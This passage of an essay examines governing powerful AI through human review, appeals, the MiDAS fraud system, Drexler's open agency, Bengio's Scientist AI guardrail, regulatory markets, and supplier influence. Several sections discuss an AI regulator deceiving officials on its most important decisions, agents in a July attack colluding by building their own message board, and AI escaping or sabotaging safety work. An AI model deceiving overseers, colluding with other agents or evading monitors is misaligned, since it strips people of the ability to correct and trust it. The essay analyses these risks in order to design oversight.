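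A single lawyer working full time for two weeks would have had less than four and a half minutes to review each of the housing department's 1,083 sections. The department may have used many lawyers, so this doesn't show that its review was careless. But an agency that adopts AI to save labour will be tempted to spend less labour on review too.

The ten officials could instead spend two hours on each of 40 cases chosen at random and let the rest of the 4,000 through without review. If 10% of the decisions were wrong, a day's sample would include at least one error 98.5% of the time. If 1% were wrong, a day's sample would include an error 33% of the time, and a five-day week's samples would include one 87% of the time. Sampling is a good way to discover that a system is failing, but it leaves nearly all of the individual mistakes in place, so the people affected would need some other way to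 get them corrected.

### Appeals against automated decisions

Michigan shows what can happen when appeals don't work. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. It followed fixed rules and was much simpler than today's AI. Over the next 22 months it made 40,195 findings of fraud without human involvement, and the agency later concluded that 85% of them were wrong. Staff had some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44% were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but human involvement clearly wasn't enough to prevent frequent errors.

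People accused through the program could face penalties of four times the disputed amount, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds. They had the right to appeal, but the agency sent many notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking, and the deadline had often passed by the time they learned of the accusation. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over the program.

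A right of appeal helps only if people hear about the decision in time, can find out the reasons, and can reach someone with the authority and the time to change it. Appeals also come mainly from people harmed by a decision. If an AI regulator wrongly approved a dangerous system, the system's owner would have no reason to appeal, and the public might not know there was anything to appeal.

### Evidence about more capable regulators

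Diella does not yet fit the definition of an AI regulator, because it has none of a public authority's power. MiDAS was only a set of rules, but it came much closer because its findings took effect unless somebody stopped them. So a system's capability is a poor guide to how much power it has. Governments can give a lot of power to a simple program, and they might give it to a superintelligent one before they understand it.

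In other respects, these cases are weak evidence about a superintelligent regulator. A far more capable system would probably not misread a housing law or mistake honest claimants for fraudsters. But the safeguards may not work on such a system. Housing staff could correct the deregulation tool because they understood the law better than it did. None of these systems was trying to deceive the people who checked it, and none had to regulate anything more intelligent than a person.

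Human approval also becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. Suppose an AI regulator makes the right yes-or-no decision 99% of the time and an official does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree in 10.8% of cases, with the AI right in 9.9% and the official right in 0.9%. An official who always overruled the AI would be wrong in 11 of every 12 disagreements, so a conscientious official would learn to defer.

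That would be sensible as long as the AI's mistakes were unintentional. If it began to mislead the official on the few most important decisions, its overall record could stay at 99%, and the official would see no reason to stop signing.

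## Proposals for many AI assistants under human authority

If an official signs whatever a machine recommends, the machine has power that nobody decided to give it. Several writers think institutions can avoid this and still get the help they need from AI by dividing the work among many AI systems and leaving the decisions to people. They mostly accept steps 1 and 2 of the case for a machine regulator, since officials in their proposals would need AI to keep up. But they want the AI systems to advise, check and carry out instructions, without the general authority of Goertzel's AI Nanny.

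### Drexler's separate roles

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested thinking of superintelligence as a large set of AI services, each doing a particular kind of task, rather than as the single mind with its own goals that most studies imagine. In a later essay, he described an "open agency", in which such services could handle a big project. People state a goal, and several AI planners propose ways to reach it. AI critics compare the plans and look for flaws. People pick a plan, or reject them all and ask for more. Other AI systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while separate monitors check the results.

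Drexler describes roles, and an extremely capable model could fill any of them. A critic could be as capable as the planner it criticises, which would satisfy step 3 without giving the critic any power to decide.

He expects this arrangement to be easier to control than a single agent. People can change a planner's goal by typing a new one. The planner has to write out its plan for other systems to follow, so people can read it too. A system with a fixed budget and deadline has little to gain from acquiring more power. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent overview of these ideas, points out that human organisations sent spacecraft to the Moon in much the same way, though no single person understood the whole project.

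The systems might still work together against the people in charge. To prevent this, the overview proposes giving them opposing roles, training them differently and limiting their communication. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to work separately built themselves a message board. This is discouraging, but OpenAI had not given them opposing roles, so the attack mainly shows that designers have to enforce the separation technically. Different training may also help less than hoped, because AI judges from different developers often make the same mistakes.

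Some work is also hard to divide. Someone drafting a law has to keep all of it in mind, because each clause affects the others. Drexler thinks merging all the roles into one system would gain little on long projects, such as building a factory, but he accepts that a single agent may be best for quick jobs like driving. Defending a network against an AI attacker is also a quick job. People would have no time to compare plans during the attack, so they would have to approve some responses in advance.

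### Scientist AI

The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants at least the checker to have no goals. He and his colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an AI is dangerous as an agent only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to answer questions with probabilities.

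Scientist AI's training would differ from that of today's language models, which first learn by imitating human text. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training data, Scientist AI should learn that somebody wrote it and treat its truth as a separate question. The training would also reward the system only for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after people act on its predictions. Otherwise it might learn to make the world more predictable instead of predicting it better.

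Scientist AI could then serve as a guardrail for another AI. It would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks at least one of them, and block the action if the probability was too high. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, refine the test by comparing the risk of releasing an answer, *p*, with the risk of withholding it, *q*. The guardrail withholds the answer if

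log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) − log(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) > *α*,

where *α* is a threshold that people set. If the risk is 1% with the answer and 0.1% without it, the left side is about 2.3 (using natural logarithms), so a threshold of 2 would block the answer and a threshold of 3 would allow it.

The threshold matters a great deal. In a simple test in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a forerunner of this work, the agent often died when the threshold was 10%, even with a guardrail that used the true risks. An agent that takes ten actions, each with a 10% chance of disaster, has a 65% chance of at least one disaster.

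Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even behind its guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, before training favours any of them. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share by. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards such errors.

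The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or groups of predictors that interact. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the system that labels the training data must do, but they don't supply a finished algorithm for it. So the proposal is a research programme with a mathematical argument behind it, and no government could buy a Scientist AI today.

The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, which is close to step 3. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the question of why anyone would then use the untrusted AI, since the trusted one would be just as capable. One answer is that Scientist AI only estimates probabilities, so tasks such as running a factory still need an agent. But a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do next and carry out the answers. Bengio and his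 colleagues acknowledge that this would turn it into an agent, and they would use another copy of it as a guardrail.

### Regulatory markets

Even with a perfect guardrail, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and make sure that companies comply. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the acceptable level of risk and that private firms do much of the work of holding companies to it. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would presumably regulate.

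They argue that governments are bad at turning legal aims into technical tests, especially when they have to do it quickly. Industry bodies are better at this but have no democratic mandate to decide, for example, how many accidents to accept for the sake of innovation. In a regulatory market, the government would set a required result, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. It would license private regulators that could show they achieve this result, and require each company to buy the services of one. The private regulators would write detailed rules, monitor the companies that hire them and fine them for violations. The government would audit the regulators and could take away their licences.

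Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will attract investment in better tools. A private regulator of banks might build an AI that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests the bank's AI systems. The regulator could also pay its engineers far more than the EU's AI Office does.

The risk is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were paid by the banks that issued mortgage securities, and they gave top ratings to many bad ones. Government audits could prevent this if failures are common enough to count, as fraudulent transactions are. They would work much less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose the government allows one catastrophe per 1,000 company-years, and a private regulator with ten customers is so lax that the true rate is ten times higher. After five years, that regulator would have a 61% chance of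 a perfect record (0.99^50). The government would have to judge it by something more frequent, such as near misses or how many planted violations it caught.

It is also unclear who would run these firms. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study that models such markets, asks whether developers would leave AI companies to start such firms or whether existing institutions would take most of the business. Former developers would know the technology, but they might have friends at the companies they inspect, own shares in them or want future jobs there.

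California has adopted a small part of the idea. Under a law that the governor signed on 9 September, reproduced on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), a state agency must set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations may accept payment from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But no company has to use one, and the law sets no targets for how safe AI must be. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows the state's standards would count as evidence but wouldn't settle the case. An earlier version would have given developers of certified AI immunity from civil lawsuits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). That immunity would have given developers a strong incentive to seek a lenient certifier.

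### One action, from plan to audit

Drexler's roles, Bengio's guardrail and a private regulator could work together. Suppose a company that runs a power grid learns of a security flaw in the software at its 400 substations. An attacker could exploit the flaw to cause a blackout, but a faulty update could cause one too. The government wants software changes to cause at most one serious blackout a year nationwide. Grid companies make about 100 such changes a year, so their private regulators require a guardrail that blocks any change with more than a 1% chance of causing a serious blackout.

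The company's AI planners suggest several ways to install the update, and the guardrail estimates the risk of each:

| Plan | Estimated risk of a serious blackout | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Update all 400 substations tonight | 3% | Blocked |
| Update 40 a night for ten nights | 0.3% a night, or 3% in total | Blocked |
| The same, with the old software ready to restore | 0.5% in total | Allowed |
| The same, if a power cut at one hospital counts as serious | 1.4% in total | Blocked |
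| The same, with the hospital's substation last, after a test of its generator | 0.6% in total | Allowed |

The second plan would have passed if the guardrail had judged each night separately. A critic could catch this, but the regulator should also have a rule against splitting a risky action into small steps. The fourth row comes from the guardrail's search for other interpretations of "serious", which the planner had taken to mean a blackout affecting thousands of homes.

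The company's chief engineer then reads the final plan and the critics' objections. She could refuse the plan, but she approves it. Because some substations would be exposed to attack for as long as ten nights, she also orders staff to cut off remote access to those still waiting for the update. Each night, the AI that installs the update receives passwords for 40 substations, which expire after two hours. A monitor built on another company's model stops the work if the voltage leaves its normal range. The private regulator later examines the records, and the government counts the blackouts.

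The engineer has to trust the figure of 0.6%, though she doesn't have to understand every line of the update. If the true risk were 3%, she would probably not find out from a single update. The regulator could test the guardrail on its predictions of minor faults, which are more common. If it gives many updates a 10% chance of a minor fault, about one in ten of them should have one. This test would not expose a system that gave accurate estimates for small faults and deceptive ones for large faults. The expiring passwords limit the damage even if every estimate is wrong.

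### Brundage and Carlsmith on AI for safety

In *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, claims only that AI can help at least a little. He points out that companies already use AI to detect misuse and to find flaws in other models' reasoning.

He also argues that "old AIs can gang up on new AIs", because training a model takes far more computation than running it. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to process one token, which is a word or part of a word. The 10^26 operations of a large training run would therefore let it process 5 × 10^14 tokens, the equivalent of several billion novels. Older models could use that much computation to examine a new model's behaviour in great detail before its release. But copies of a model share its blind spots, so the extra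 computation is more useful for checking more material than for having more copies check the same material.

Finally, AI could help people make better decisions. For example, two governments negotiating a treaty could both give secret information to a mediator AI, which would suggest a compromise without revealing what either had told it. Both would first need to be convinced that it worked as promised. Brundage warns that none of this will happen automatically, since the computing power could go to advertising instead. Some defences also depend on physical work, such as distributing a better vaccine in time to help in a fast pandemic.

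The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks help from AI may be essential, because AI is also speeding up the development of more capable AI. He describes a race between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build stronger systems, which help build still stronger ones. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can already use safely help with alignment research, security and testing, which lets people safely use stronger systems that help even more. The safety loop can succeed by outpacing the capability loop or by making that loop easier to restrain.

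A simple calculation illustrates the race. Suppose people could safely control a system four times as capable as today's best. If capability doubles every four months and the level people can control doubles every six, their margin of safety after *t* months is

4 × 2^(*t*/6 − *t*/4) = 4 × 2^(−*t*/12),

so it is gone (a ratio of 1) after two years. If developers stopped increasing capability for six months while safety work continued, the margin would double and would last 18 months longer, including the pause itself. Real capability is not a single number, and Carlsmith notes that a pause would also deprive the safety loop of stronger AI to help with the work.

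For safety to keep up without a very long pause, AI has to speed up safety research about as much as it speeds up capability research. People must be able to recognise good safety research, and the AI must not secretly do it badly or use the work to escape. Companies also have to give safety research enough time and computing power. The first two conditions are already in doubt. Researchers can quickly measure whether a change makes a model better at programming, but measuring whether it makes the model more honest is much harder. METR also found that current models are poor at designing AI evaluations.

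Carlsmith suggests concentrating any pause on a "sweet spot", when AI could help greatly with safety but could not take over even if it tried. He acknowledges that this stage may be very short or may not exist. He also understands why people distrust companies that race towards danger and promise to brake at the last moment. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of MIRI, whose researchers drafted the treaty on superintelligence, think AI can't safely do safety work until people have made major progress on alignment, probably after finding ways to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI's help that early, but agrees that restraint is extremely important.

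### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governing AI will require anything so unusual. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganise around it. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a very capable system can do little harm if people restrict what it can reach. They therefore recommend familiar safeguards such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

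The July attack supports these proposals in some ways. The agents exploited ordinary weaknesses, and OpenAI's existing monitors would probably have caught the agents sooner if they had been in use. But OpenAI understood these safeguards very well and still failed to use them. Slow adoption by the rest of the economy didn't provide protection either, because the experimental model had never left the company that made it.

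Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were adopting AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, and that controls on access might not contain a system much more intelligent than its controllers. In a later joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two groups agreed that a sufficiently general and capable AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they still disagreed about whether it would arrive soon.

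*What will be left for us to work on?*, a later piece in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, defends their framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. It takes that possibility seriously without "losing sleep over it". The exception matters because the arguments for an AI regulator are mostly about what happens after such a discontinuity. METR's finding that AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic is a reason to worry about a discontinuity more than they do, although that speedup falls well short of AI that improves itself without people.

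### Who supplies the regulator's AI

A regulator that needs very capable AI will probably have to get it from one of the companies it regulates. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra expects people to rely more and more on AI for protection from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company got far enough ahead, its competitors' models would be too weak to counter its own, and Cotra writes, "We might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude."

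The leading companies are only a few months apart, but that lead could become a large gap in ability. At METR's recent rate, the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, so a three-month lead means the leader's AI can do tasks about 1.8 times as long. If AI progressed ten times faster, the same lead would mean tasks more than 300 times as long. The leader's AI might then run much of the government's security while remaining loyal to the company or its chief executive. Or the company might keep its best model for itself and not sell anyone the means of checking it.

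The US government has already had a dispute with a supplier over this kind of influence. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood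 in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning applies at least as well to regulators. A company that can change how its model behaves could make the model overlook the company's own violations, and the regulator might never notice. Even an honest supplier could restrict the model at a bad moment, as commercial safety filters did when Hugging Face was investigating the July attack.

But a supplier's influence can also protect the public by acting as a check on the government's power. Anthropic was trying to limit what the government could do to its own citizens. A government with complete control of a very capable AI could carry out mass surveillance without needing thousands of officials who might refuse or talk to a journalist.

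### More suppliers and outside supervisors

The simplest remedy is for an agency to buy models from several companies and never use a company's own model to investigate that company. This would protect the agency from a supplier that withdrew or secretly manipulated its model, but not from mistakes that all the models share. It also requires several companies at the frontier. Cotra warns that trying to keep them equally advanced would make the race tighter and leave each company less time for safety.

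She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model that they use internally, so that no company could keep a much stronger model to itself. But criminals could buy these models too, and OpenAI's experimental model would have been dangerous to sell in July. A narrower rule could give access only to regulators and approved auditors. That would help with inspection but do less to stop the company from using its advantage over everyone else.

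An agency could also run a model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. No supplier could switch it off or change it remotely. But downloadable models may be less capable than the ones the agency has to inspect, and their developers could have hidden flaws in them. A government could train its own model, but that would be very expensive, and someone outside the government would need to check it.

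Cotra also proposes making companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing this. Such a model might refuse to help its maker deceive an inspector. It would offer less protection from a government that could change the law, and models would often have to act before a court had settled what the law meant. Both of her proposals need a third party to verify that companies comply.

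*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a third party needs the power to block as well as inspect. In September, Anthropic said it would give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and OpenAI made the same commitment. The paper proposes a supervisor inside each company who could also block large training runs, the release of very capable models and the use of agents outside a sandbox. A pooled fund would pay the supervisors, so that no company could punish its supervisor by withholding money. Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts, depended on Enron for its fees, and both firms collapsed.

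They also want companies to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every 90 days and its only review team needs 120 days to check each one. The team would finish checking the fourth model 210 days after it was built, and by then the company would have finished two more. More reviewers or better AI tools could clear the backlog. Otherwise, the company would have to wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that the length of a review doesn't show how good it was, so they treat the two numbers as a warning and not a measure of safety.

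Inside the company, a named person would have the right to refuse each important decision, and the record would show who had overruled a warning. Every AI agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. Someone with the right to refuse needs only a reason to doubt the AI's plan, not a better plan, so refusing is more realistic than directing a superintelligence. But a person who can't follow the plan may still struggle to know when to refuse.

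Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies adopting it. They concede that a supervisor appointed by contract could not bind an unwilling company, which might withdraw or move its work abroad. Binding such a company would require a law. A named person also cannot stop a system that acts before anyone can respond, so the decision to let such a system run would need as much care as any other irreversible decision.

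Rosenbacke and colleagues write that the power to stop a system is "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. Agencies could test their power to stop their own AI by switching it off for a day and seeing which of their duties staff can still perform.
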